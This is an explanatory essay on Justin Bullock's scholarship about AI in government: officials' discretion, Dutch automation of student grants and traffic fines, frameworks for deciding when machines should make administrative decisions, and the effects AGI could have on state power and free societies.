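# Justin B. Bullock on AI governance, bureaucratic discretion and AGI

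## Who is Justin Bullock, and why does he start from officials' discretion?

Justin B. Bullock is a scholar of public administration, the study of how government agencies make decisions and carry out the law. He writes about what happens to government when machines take over decisions that officials used to make. He is the lead editor of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024). Since leaving a tenured university post, he has worked mainly in AI policy research and advocacy. Much of his academic work builds on the idea of discretion, the freedom an official has to use judgement when applying a rule or carrying out a task.

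### From unemployment insurance to AI policy

Bullock finished a doctorate in public administration and policy at the University of Georgia in 2014, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and became an assistant professor at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. In his dissertation, he tried to model how the structure of the US Unemployment Insurance programme produces errors, which he measured as improper payments. He later described this work on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

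By his own account, Bullock knew very little about the AI debate until about 2016. Popular work by the podcaster Sam Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark led him to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

In the same introduction, Bullock announced that he would resign his tenured associate professorship on 1 July to get away from the "weird pressures and incentives" of a large research university. He didn't give the year, but it was probably 2021, because he finished his doctorate in Georgia in 2014 and said he had then spent seven years in Texas. He stayed connected to academia as an affiliate associate professor at the University of Washington's Evans School, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Justin Bullock*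 page.

He then became a senior researcher at Convergence Analysis, a research institute. His forum posts include a research agenda, published with three colleagues in May 2024, and a February 2025 report on a conference about AI's economic effects. In *UN Summit of the Future*, written for the Global Governance Institute, Mema and Bullock (2024) called for an international body to oversee AI.

He now works at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. In October 2026, ARI's *Team* page listed him as vice president of policy, and also as a non-resident senior fellow at the Global Governance Institute and a lecturer at Texas A&M. Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI names the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among its donors and says it takes no money from for-profit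 corporations. ARI's leadership takes responsibility for its policy positions, so an ARI position is not by itself evidence of what Bullock thinks.

Bullock has been reported as affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but GovAI's *Team* page did not list him as staff or as an affiliate in November 2026. He may have been affiliated in the past, or he may have been confused with his fellow editors Anton Korinek and Baobao Zhang. Oxford University Press's page for the Handbook lists GovAI posts for both of them but none for Bullock.

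### One claim, three kinds of agency

Suppose a student applies for a grant whose size depends on her parents' income. Her parents run a small shop and have never kept proper accounts, so there is no reliable figure for their income. An official has to estimate it, ask for more documents or refuse the application, and the freedom to choose among these options is discretion. Bullock values discretion because it often lets people decide "in a humane and contextualized way".

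The example resembles a real case. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computers changed the Dutch student-grant agency over several decades. The agency's officers had to estimate some parents' income, including that of shopkeepers without adequate accounts. Bovens and Zouridis described three stages, and the same claim is treated differently at each.

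In the first stage, the agency was a street-level bureaucracy, in which front-line staff decide cases face to face. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, who made the term famous in 1980, argued that these staff's decisions effectively become the policy. The Dutch officers knew most of their students, because the group changed little from year to year. They sometimes telephoned to ask how a student was getting on, or rang the dean. An officer handling the shopkeepers' daughter's case could estimate the family's income from what the officer knew about them. Officers could also use this freedom to give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The main check was that supervisors had to sign off decisions.

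Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Their role grew because, as Bovens and Zouridis explain, automating one step of a process forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A printed template needs fixed categories of decision, which need a standard method of assessment, which in turn needs a fixed list of facts to collect. By the early 1980s officers were formally responsible for each grant but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. This was becoming a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff handle cases through software that has already determined most of the decision.

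A new Student Finance Act completed the change in 1986. It specified the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the old officers. The processors typed in what the student had written, and the computer calculated and printed the result. For the shopkeepers' daughter, the outcome would now depend on how the Act and the form defined income. A person would consider her family's circumstances only if she filed a formal objection.

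From about 1996 the agency began to do without the form processors too. Students entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to those of other bodies, including the tax authorities, which supplied income figures. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy, an agency where software decides most cases and the main human choices are about how to design it. The transition was still under way when they wrote. Once it was complete, the software would calculate the grant from whatever income the tax authorities had on record for the shopkeepers, without any official opening the file.

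In such an agency, judgement moves to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who choose the definitions, make vague terms precise and decide which databases to connect. Their choices can be legally wrong. The Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation designers had used when they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm. Designers' mistakes can also harm more people. An officer who misjudged one shopkeeper's income harmed one student, but a designer who picks a bad definition of income before anyone has applied can harm every student with self-employed parents.

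Bovens and Zouridis did not want the old officers back. Software cannot look out of the window to see who came by car, and they cited research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But Groothuis and Svensson also found that most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level arrangement might be the worst of the three. This is a single study of early expert systems, but it is evidence against the assumption that an official working beside a machine will catch its errors.

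Full automation makes decisions rigid, and their second case, Dutch traffic fines, shows this more starkly than the grants do. Before 1990, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might persuade the prosecutor to reduce the fine. Afterwards, cameras recorded the speed, a central agency issued a fixed penalty, and the law no longer permitted a reduction on that ground. Bovens and Zouridis regarded this as a new form of arbitrariness, caused by ignoring circumstances rather than by an official's prejudice. They proposed hardship clauses, which let citizens point out facts that an algorithm doesn't consider, along with public access to the decision trees and parliamentary checks on how agencies translate law into software. A hardship clause would let the shopkeepers' daughter ask a person to consider her case, but only if she knew about it.

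Bovens and Zouridis applied the three stages only to large agencies that process thousands of similar legal cases, and they expected automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then form. A law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to turn into an algorithm. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

Bullock's work starts at about that point. The software in the Dutch agencies followed rules its designers had written, while machine learning systems find patterns in data and can attempt tasks that nobody has reduced to if/then rules. His 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, is about which of those tasks to hand over to AI. He and later co-authors use the term "artificial discretion" to mean using AI, in place of or alongside human judgement, for tasks that require nontrivial decisions.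 Bullock prefers to ask which tasks to automate rather than which roles. In the grants office, one officer both confirmed that the student was enrolled and estimated her parents' income, but a machine might do the first task well and the second badly.

He thinks the idea can also apply to machines. Max Weber, the German sociologist known for his classic account of bureaucracy, described officials who have authority over only certain tasks and whose superiors promote them to larger ones as they prove themselves. On LessWrong, Bullock suggested that designers could limit narrow AI systems in a similar way when many of them work together towards a common goal. A reader objected that bureaucracies are notorious for Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops serving its purpose once people aim at the measure itself. Bullock agreed but said that many failures of bureaucracy come from limits on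 information and communication, which AI might ease. He called these thoughts "still in progress", and they are better read as a research idea than as a tested design.

### The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance

The Handbook is Bullock's largest attempt to bring those two literatures together. It was online by February 2022, and the hardback followed in April 2024. Of his six fellow editors, Yu-Che Chen and Matthew Young work in public administration, Johannes Himmelreich combines that field with philosophy, Valerie Hudson studies international affairs, Korinek is an economist and Zhang studies the politics of AI. The book has 49 chapters in nine sections. The early sections cover basic concepts, values such as fairness and privacy, and the design of regulation. Later sections cover how agencies use and assess AI, what workers and the public think, economics, domestic policy and international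 politics.

Bullock and colleagues use "AI governance" to mean both how AI influences systems of governance and how those systems influence AI. This is broader than the common use of the phrase, which refers to rules that bind AI companies. The student's claim fits both parts of their definition, because software changes how the agency makes decisions and the law determines what software the agency may use.

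Bullock co-wrote the introduction with the other six editors and edited the opening section and the closing one, on international politics. He also co-wrote a chapter on government agencies, *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (Bullock, Huang and colleagues, 2022). It considers the use of AI alongside two classic accounts of administration, Weber's and that of Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited knowledge and attention make decisions inside organisations. Bullock and his colleagues worry mainly about dehumanisation and the loss of human control. They expect human officials to keep a smaller range of tasks, managers to lose some of their control, and the structure of bureaucracy itself to change. The Dutch grants office helps illustrate the loss of control. A supervisor there could ask an officer to justify an estimate before signing it, but a manager may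 have no comparable way to question an AI system.

The book's *Table of Contents* lists a chapter on AI in the adjudication of US Social Security claims, two of whose four authors had worked at the Social Security Administration, alongside chapters by Allan Dafoe of DeepMind and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Aligned with Whom?*, by Korinek and Avital Balwit, is about whose goals an AI system ought to serve. Public administration has long studied a version of the problem that AI alignment researchers often treat as new, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the older version, a legislature tries to get thousands of officials to pursue its aims, and the officials must interpret what those aims are. Chapters by economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who wrote *Harms of AI*, and chapters on military power and US–China relations cover pressures from markets and rival states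 that a study of one agency would miss.

The Handbook collects chapters from different disciplines without combining them into a single theory, and its reception reflects that. On the publisher's page, the reviewer Kevin Macnish calls it "a fair starting point" for understanding how different disciplines see the problem, and recommends it to undergraduates and newcomers. The project also took shape before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. Bullock tried to bring the fields closer together in *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025), written with Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier. The paper traces the effects of AGI from single bureaucratic decisions to the structure of organisations and then to democratic processes.

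## When should a government decision be left to a machine?

In the conference paper *Reforming Administration* (2018), Bullock suggested that intelligent machines might soon be the best choice for many administrative decisions, including some that software designers had only recently taken over from front-line staff. Bullock was more selective in the 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy*, arguing that the choice between an official and a machine should depend largely on how complex and uncertain the task is.

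### Complexity and uncertainty

The essay is theoretical and contains no new data. It starts from the claim that discretion depends on intelligence, because an official who departs from the standard answer has to notice what is unusual about a case and work out what follows from it. If that is right, a machine with enough of the right kind of intelligence could in principle exercise discretion too, and an agency can compare it with a human official.

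Neither people nor AI systems are better in every respect. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, a French-language summary of Bullock's essay, reports that he credits people with all the abilities that complex administrative work requires. But people have limited rationality, and bias and error affect how they apply the law. AI systems are efficient, easy to copy and sometimes better than people, though they can put psychological distance between an agency and the citizens it deals with. They also spread quickly while many of their problems remain unsolved.

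Bullock bases the choice between AI and human judgement on a task's complexity and uncertainty, drawing partly on the organisational theorist Charles Perrow's 1967 classification of work. Complexity is roughly how far cases depart from normal procedure, and uncertainty is roughly how hard it is to know the right response. Nzobonimpa (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty*, describes the result as a two-by-two grid. AI should dominate where both properties are low, and human judgement where both are high.

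Fining a driver who runs a red light is an easy task. Its complexity is low because most violations look alike, and its uncertainty is low because a photograph usually shows what happened and the law fixes the penalty. A camera and a database can issue the fine, and they will apply the same rule whoever owns the car. Bullock thought that automating tasks like this could make decisions fairer by removing opportunities for favouritism.

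A police officer at a domestic dispute has a much harder task. The couple may give conflicting accounts, a child may be in the next room, and one partner may be too frightened to speak. Each of these facts changes what the officer should do, so complexity is high. Uncertainty is also high because the officer cannot know whether an arrest will end the violence or make it worse. Bullock would leave this decision to the officer, although software might help by showing earlier calls to the same address.

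Many tasks are harder to place. Université Laval lists student loan applications among the work that computers have already taken over, and most applications probably are easy. But a few are hard, such as that of the Dutch shopkeepers' daughter, whose parents had no reliable accounts. An agency that automates the whole task therefore needs a way to spot the hard applications before the machine decides them. The grid's two mixed boxes, which Nzobonimpa set aside to keep the contrast clear, may also contain some of the most disputed decisions. For example, a forecast of whether a prisoner will reoffend can rest on a short list of recorded facts and still be very uncertain.

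Automating the tasks in the easy box could save a lot of staff time. Deloitte projected in 2017 that automation could free between 96.7 million and 1.2 billion hours of US federal staff time a year, though that range is too wide to be much use for planning. But Nzobonimpa also doubts that the easy box is as safe as it looks. A task that is easy for the agency may be difficult for the citizen, and the grid can miss this because it measures the difficulty of the decision. For example, British councils have used voice assistants such as Alexa in social care for older people, who are often left out of the design of these products and may not understand how they work.

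### Artificial discretion and its five tests

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) developed the idea into a way of evaluating one decision at a time, by comparing AI with what an official would do in the same circumstances without its help. This matters because officials make mistakes too. They may predict badly whether a child needs foster care, decide differently when they are tired, fine some groups of drivers more than others, or steer contracts to political allies. Young and colleagues thought AI could improve on this by handling more cases, lowering the cost of each and raising the quality of decisions.

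They were confident about scale and cost but more cautious about quality. Software already read the amounts on handwritten cheques well enough to replace the staff who used to check them, but that was little evidence of how well software would handle foster care. To weigh the gains against the risks, they borrowed five criteria from Lester Salamon, a scholar of how governments choose their policy tools.

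| Criterion | The case for AI | The concern |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | It often outperforms people on low-discretion tasks. | Nobody knows at what level of discretion the advantage ends. |
| Efficiency | It is cheaper for any single task it can complete. | Agencies may give savings too much weight. |
| Equity | It may reduce prejudice and inconsistency. | Predictive policing shows that it can also treat people and places unfairly. |
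| Manageability | It gives elected politicians more control over how staff carry out policy. | Easy expansion invites overambitious and needlessly complex projects. |
| Political feasibility | People may accept it where it achieves good results that human minds could not. | There is no settled view of which uses are legitimate. |

Unlike the other criteria, efficiency doesn't, on this account, depend on how much discretion a task needs. A machine that can complete a task at all will do it more cheaply than an official. A manager who looks mainly at cost will therefore favour automation for both easy and hard decisions, and any argument for keeping an official has to rely on the other four criteria.

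This helps explain why Young and colleagues reserved full automation mainly for low-discretion work. Such tasks are often dull and repetitive, which leads people to do them badly, and they are usually numerous enough to justify the cost of building a system. They preferred that AI advise an official when a task has less structure, data are scarce, or a good outcome is hard to define.

The framework makes an exception to its general rule by also allowing automation where the quality of decisions varies a lot from one official to another. This exception could be large. Officials can differ most where they have the most discretion, so it could favour automating some of the decisions that the general rule leaves to people. Foster care is an obvious candidate. The framework doesn't settle whether the rule or the exception should take priority in such cases.

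Two studies also provide some evidence on political feasibility. Nzobonimpa cites one by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey in which people thought AI more efficient than officials but less capable of treating people equitably. In the other, on tax, Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs found that people trusted decisions less when AI made them. Both measured perceptions, which may change as people get used to the technology, and neither shows that the AI decisions were worse.

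### Objections that better machines would not remove

Bullock's grid and the five criteria depend heavily on whether an official or a machine does the job better, and the answer will change as AI improves. Some critics raise objections that would still apply if the machine became more accurate than the official.

Young and colleagues count consistency as a benefit, but an agency that reduces arbitrary differences between officials can also lose their kindness. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that an AI system in government often resembles an indifferent street-level official. Human staff differ in their moral dispositions. One caseworker is strict, another goes out of their way to help, and a third just wants to clear the queue. If one system replaces them all, every applicant meets the same indifference. How much this matters depends on what the staff were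 like. In the old Dutch grants office, for example, some of the differences came from prejudice against girls.

Anastasopoulos (2025) objects in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* that democratic government requires officials who can give reasons and answer for their decisions. Algorithms work from statistical regularities, so they can mishandle unusual cases and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. He would keep humans in control of decisions that involve fairness, equity or rights, with AI in a supporting role.

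Anastasopoulos's test can give a different answer from Bullock's grid. Suppose an agency stops a claimant's benefit because she missed an appointment. The rule is simple and the agency's records show she missed it, so complexity and uncertainty both look low and the grid would have the decision automated. Yet the decision takes away her income, and she may have been in hospital that day. Anastasopoulos would want an official to be able to hear her explanation. His test seems better suited to this case, because it considers how the decision affects her as well as how difficult it is to make. It is also more expensive, since a great many routine decisions affect someone's rights. Keeping an official involved is not enough by itself, because officials may rely too heavily on the software, as some did with early Dutch expert systems.

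McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, questions the term "artificial discretion", arguing that an algorithm has no discretion. In his view, the danger is that automation changes the relationships between the people and institutions that do have it, and constrains officials whom the legislature meant to use their judgement. The disagreement is partly about words, since Young and colleagues define discretion broadly enough for software to exercise it. But McCann's usage has a practical advantage, because someone who wants to challenge a decision then has to look for the person who chose to rely on the machine. Bullock's vocabulary makes it easier to compare a machine's performance with an official's, but also easier to overlook the person who chose to use the machine.

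### Health insurance auditors and police officers

The objections so far concern what should happen. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) studied actual practice by comparing the use of AI in health insurance auditing and policing, which they chose because the two differ so strongly. Auditors look for improper payments, largely in records that are already on a computer. Police officers deal with people face to face, often in situations that standard forms don't cover.

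They concluded that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" as a function of bureaucratic form. If agencies were lined up from street-level to system-level, "nonlinear" would mean that equal steps along the row do not bring equal changes in the effect. "Nonmonotonic" would mean that the effect grows along part of the row and shrinks along another. For instance, AI might reduce discretion more and more over the first part of the row and then less and less over the rest.

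The comparison between auditing and policing is a useful counterexample to the view that AI affects discretion in the same way everywhere. However, it cannot establish the shape of the curve, because it takes at least three points to see a line change direction. The claim about the curve must therefore rest on the theory or on differences between tasks within each service. The comparison also cannot isolate the cause, because the two services differ in their data, their legal powers and the danger of the work, as well as in bureaucratic form.

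Bullock and colleagues also suggested that AI may speed up the move towards system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that had resisted it. Policing is the natural example, since Bovens and Zouridis had left open whether it would ever change as the grants office had. Two cases make this a reasonable hypothesis, which a study of many agencies over several years could test.

Discretion may move instead of disappearing, which complicates any such study. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, professional roles and citizens. They cite Bullock's work for the view that AI reduces discretion in routine tasks and can improve decisions in complex ones, and add that automating routine work frees staff for cases that need judgement. If they are right,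 a researcher who watches only front-line staff may record a loss of discretion when a manager or software designer has gained it. Records can also mislead researchers. Goldsmith and Yang describe a 2007 study of Dutch subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar, in which the computer system logged officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Goldsmith and Yang's paper is mainly conceptual, so it explains what to look for but does not show how often redistribution happens.

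In *Risk Management in the AI Era*, a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Bullock and Young (2020) advised managers facing these choices to list the good and bad outcomes of an AI tool and estimate how likely each one is. They divided decisions into those about serving the public directly (such as policing or zoning), those about running an organisation (such as budgets and staffing), and those that set rules for everyone.

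Their two case studies are of Bryan, Texas, and Syracuse, New York. Bryan was one of the first US cities to offer residents rides in self-driving shuttles. Syracuse invested in infrastructure for autonomous vehicles and other AI tools while preparing a strategy for managing their risks. Both cities had to think about safety and public trust. Neither case is mainly about an official's judgement on a citizen's claim, so they offer little evidence on whether the complexity and uncertainty grid works.

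### What counts as AI

Much of this literature treats "AI" as one thing, and that makes its conclusions hard to apply. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide it into five types:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote.
- Glass-box systems learn from data in a way that experts can inspect. One in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect.
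- Black-box systems learn patterns that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect.
- General-purpose systems, such as large language models, have broad training, usually by an outside company, and agencies adapt them to particular jobs.
- Agentic systems pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings.

They then examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 55% of them, they could not tell which type of system the paper was about. In 31%, the authors used one type of system to motivate their work but studied another, and in 41%, the authors drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. No paper studied an agentic system. A second researcher reviewed each criticism and could remove it but not add new ones, so the true rates may be higher. But that researcher knew what the first had flagged, which could have encouraged agreement.

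Rystrøm and colleagues do not report how Bullock's own papers fared. Their sample draws on the journals that published his 2019 essay, the artificial discretion paper and the 2020 comparison, so any of these could be in it. They refer directly to his work only once, and favourably, citing the 2020 paper when they explain that a general term can be appropriate because a point about the opacity of AI may hold for every system that learns from data.

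Their criticism still applies to the grid. Student loans and traffic fines are among its easy tasks, and the Dutch agencies successfully automated both with hand-coded rules, but that doesn't show that a language model would do equally well. Nzobonimpa also puts chatbots in the easy box, arguing that answering enquiries is routine. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which used general-purpose models to advise business owners, wrongly told them that they could take a share of their workers' tips. The label "chatbot" covers questions about employment law as well as simpler ones about opening hours. An agency using the grid would need to ask how complex and uncertain the questions are, and then whether anyone has tested this particular system on them.

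### How ordinary work can do serious harm

Young and colleagues listed a greater capacity for "administrative evil" among the risks of artificial discretion. The public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour used this term for serious harm that people do in the course of their ordinary duties, often without seeing it as harm. No one needs to be cruel for this to happen, since each person does only a small part of the work, which seems reasonable.

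In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil*, Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim (2021) described several ways in which AI could make such harm more likely, while accepting that it might sometimes prevent it. One is quantification bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever an agency can count. For example, as Nzobonimpa recounts, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a US health care algorithm discriminated against Black patients because it set priorities using data on spending instead of how ill people were. Spending was easy to measure, and staff who followed the scores could believe they were being objective.

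Misaligned organisational values can do similar damage even when the measurements are accurate. An agency under pressure to cut improper payments may build a system that is very good at finding people who were overpaid but never checks for those who were underpaid. The system then helps the agency meet its target at the expense of the programme's purpose. Inscrutability makes this harder to notice, because neither the caseworker nor the claimant can see why the system flagged a file. AI exuberance, or excessive enthusiasm for the technology, adds to the risk by leading managers to adopt a system before they have good evidence that it works.

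Centralised control is the most awkward of these risks for the earlier work on artificial discretion. In that work, Young and colleagues counted elected politicians' ability to carry out their policies without relying on human bureaucrats as a gain in manageability. But bureaucrats can obstruct cruel policies as well as good ones, by refusing to carry them out, delaying them or telling a journalist. Replacing them with software leaves a government with fewer people to persuade. Whether this is an improvement depends on who is in charge and what they want, which cannot be learned by analysing a single task.

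The 2021 paper offers propositions for researchers to test but does not measure how often AI causes this kind of harm. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests the concern is realistic. The tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Rystrøm and colleagues judge that a black-box risk-scoring model was a likely cause.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not have this effect. They argue that the way an organisation is designed creates what they call "ethics sinks", where responsibility is lost between people and machines. On this view, using an algorithm did not make the parents' treatment unavoidable. An agency can decide in advance which official must answer for a system's decisions, and give that official the power to stop the system.

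## What would AGI do to government and to free societies?

Bullock's work from 2019 to 2021 mostly concerned machines that were good at some tasks and bad at others. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier consider machines that are at least as good as people at nearly all tasks. They argue that AGI could make government far more capable but could also endanger political freedom, either by making the state too strong for its citizens to control or by leaving it too weak to govern. Hammond was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, and Krier was at Google DeepMind. Because the paper is joint work, Bullock may not hold every view in it.

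### The narrow corridor

The framework comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. They argued that liberty survives only where the state and society balance each other's power. The state has to be strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society has to be strong enough to restrain the state. They call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or provide basic services an "absent Leviathan". The corridor between the two is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power.

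New technology can upset the balance. Bullock, Hammond and Krier cite research suggesting that factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which favoured democracy. Early twentieth-century democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

AGI could make society easier or harder for governments to monitor. Governments can regulate only what they can see, and the political scientist James C. Scott described much of what states do as making society "legible" to officials. Today someone may look through a camera's recordings after a crime, whereas an AI system could watch every camera all the time. But citizens, companies and criminals could also use AI to set up financial structures or false identities that officials cannot untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than any government agency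 could follow.

The authors illustrate the danger of an overly strong state with Tesla's 2022 recall of self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions, and traffic officers can overlook it. Once software is driving, the regulator can see every rolling stop and forbid them all. The authors call this "perfect enforcement" and worry about it because many laws are tolerable only if officials do not apply them literally.

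They see one benefit in strict enforcement, which exposes badly written laws and may lead legislators to fix them. The Dutch traffic fines are a reason to doubt that legislators will reliably do so, because Dutch traffic law became less forgiving when enforcement became automatic. The Tesla case also shows that control doesn't require watching anyone. The regulator changed the behaviour of a whole fleet by having one company change its software.

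### Single decisions: the artificial bureaucrat

The authors trace AGI's effects on government at three levels, starting with single decisions. In 2019, Bullock and his co-authors on artificial discretion mostly reserved full automation for simple, repetitive decisions. The 2025 paper drops that limit for a world with AGI, where most government tasks would by default be assigned to an "artificial bureaucrat", an AI agent that fills a role in an organisation instead of performing a single task. Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim had explored the idea in a 2020 conference paper, *Creation of Artificial Bureaucrats*, in which AI agents work alongside human officials.

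Bullock had always compared machines with officials. The same comparison applies to AGI, although a much better machine changes the result. The move from performing tasks to filling whole roles is a bigger change. For example, an AGI agent working as a policy analyst might have to advise on a change to licensing rules. It could assign separate sub-agents to read the regulations, check the case law and contact outside parties for data, then combine the results for a human administrator to approve or reject. The agent would decide which questions to ask as well as answer them, and the administrator might never learn which questions it had left out.

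The authors expect many civil servants to become supervisors of AI agents, but would leave some work to people, such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

They also think AGI could make decisions fairer, and give the example of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low-paid workers. The tax authority audits claimants at a high rate, and this falls heavily on Black single mothers. The authors attribute this partly to crude audit software, which can start an audit automatically only when a tax return is simple, as these claimants' returns are. A more capable system could recognise when a small discrepancy was harmless and could also work through the complicated returns of the rich.

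This is a good argument that better software would remove one cause of the unfairness, but an agency could also use that software to audit the same claimants more thoroughly at little extra cost. AGI makes it possible to remove leniency, as Tesla's recall did, or to add it, as the improved audits would. How claimants are treated will depend on how the agency tells the system to handle small errors.

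### Rebuilding the agency

The authors describe two ways to rebuild a whole agency around AGI, one based on Herbert Simon's ideas and the other on Max Weber's. Bullock had already used both theorists in 2022, in *Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control*, written with Hsini Huang and Kim, and in the Handbook chapter on public organisations.

Simon started from bounded rationality. People consider only a few options, remember imperfectly and have little time for any one decision, so organisations divide up problems and pass information between staff. An agency built as one vast AGI system would need to do much less of this. The system could copy itself to handle thousands of cases at once, share what each copy had learned and change the flow of information as needed. This would take the system-level bureaucracy much further than the Dutch grants agency did. The agency's software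 could only apply a fixed definition of income to the shopkeepers, whereas an AGI system might ask for their invoices and estimate what they earned.

Weber's ideal bureaucracy has offices with defined powers, a hierarchy, written records and trained staff who follow rules. In the other design, AI agents fill those offices. The authors expect AGI agents to cope better than people with each of four pressures that Weber saw on modern administration. The agents would work faster, stay dispassionate, treat similar cases alike and master more complicated law.

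The Weberian design looks safer for liberty because courts and legislators can inspect its separate offices and written records. But the separation could be superficial. If the agent that refuses a licence and the agent that hears the appeal are copies of one model, the appeal may repeat the original mistake.

Dispassion also has drawbacks. Vredenburgh's worry about uniformly indifferent AI officials applies directly to an agency staffed by dispassionate AI. Schmitz and Bryson add that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle, so an agency that loses this variety may be less able to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones. Bullock, Hammond and Krier accept much of this. They discuss the routes to administrative evil that Bullock and others identified in 2021, and suggest that centralised control may be the most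 important. They write that if a few people control a government's AGI systems and nobody has deliberately spread that control, the result is incompatible with a free society.

### Voting through a digital twin

The third level is the public's influence over what government does. The authors consider "digital twins", AI models that predict what a particular citizen would want and could speak or vote on the citizen's behalf. They cite Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues (2024), who built simple versions from people's demographic details and their choices between pairs of policies, and Majumdar and colleagues (2024), who found that language models could simulate the results of simple ballots fairly consistently.

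The authors acknowledge that both are far from a faithful proxy. They suggest that a twin that represented someone correctly in 99% of cases could reasonably stand in when that person lacked the time or knowledge to take part. Citizens could then comment on far more decisions than they do now, and elected representatives might spend their time overseeing the AGI system instead of speaking for constituents.

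A 99% success rate is less reassuring when millions of twins share a fault. Suppose 50.5% of citizens favour a proposal and 49.5% oppose it. If 1% of all twins wrongly vote against it, the proposal loses by the same margin it should have won by. Random errors would largely cancel out, but twins built on the same model could easily err in the same direction. The authors' own concerns are whether the system does what people want, whether it is accurate, and whether people lose some dignity by handing over their part in public life. Dignity would remain a problem even with a perfect twin. People change their minds by arguing with one another, and those who send a twin to a meeting lose that chance.

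### The proposed remedies

To limit surveillance, Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data without seeing all of it. For example, a benefits agency could confirm that a claimant's income was below a threshold without receiving her bank statements. They also want governments to invest in making AI decisions explainable, combine AI with human administrators, keep artificial bureaucrats accountable to elected officials and test new arrangements locally. They praise Community Notes on the social network X as a model, where users add context to misleading posts, an algorithm favours notes that people of different political views find helpful, and anyone can inspect the code.

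Bullock gave his own version in an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the same month as the paper. He compared democracy to a high-wire act and AGI to a hurricane. He asked policymakers for technical safeguards, human oversight and planning exercises in which governments at every level rehearse governing with advanced AI everywhere. His most specific proposal would require an algorithm to explain its recommendation to an official "who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes".

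Some of these remedies depend on people being able to follow what an AI system is doing. The paper presented models that write out their reasoning for auditors to read as somewhat promising, but noted that researchers were still studying how faithful those accounts are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes research that drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable.

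Most of the remedies also guard against a state that is too strong, and a few could weaken one that is already struggling. For example, encryption can protect money launderers as well as dissidents. The authors recognise this and suggest legal procedures for breaching privacy in defined circumstances, though a government that can breach privacy lawfully could also do so unlawfully. To guard against the absent Leviathan, they mainly want governments to adopt AI fast enough to keep up, and raise the possibility of restricting access to the most dangerous capabilities.

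### Does better government follow "by definition"?

Much of the case for artificial bureaucrats rests on the claim that AGI may "by definition" have an absolute advantage over people in scale, cost and quality. The paper concludes from this that good governance "would essentially demand" widespread automation, but neither of its two definitions of AGI supports the claim.

The introduction describes AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities on all decision-making tasks, so such a system might only match people. Later, the paper adopts a level called "Expert AGI" from work by Morris and colleagues, meaning AI that does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults in many, though not necessarily all, kinds of mental work. Such a system might still be poor at judging whether a frightened child is telling the truth. Neither definition mentions what the system would cost to run.

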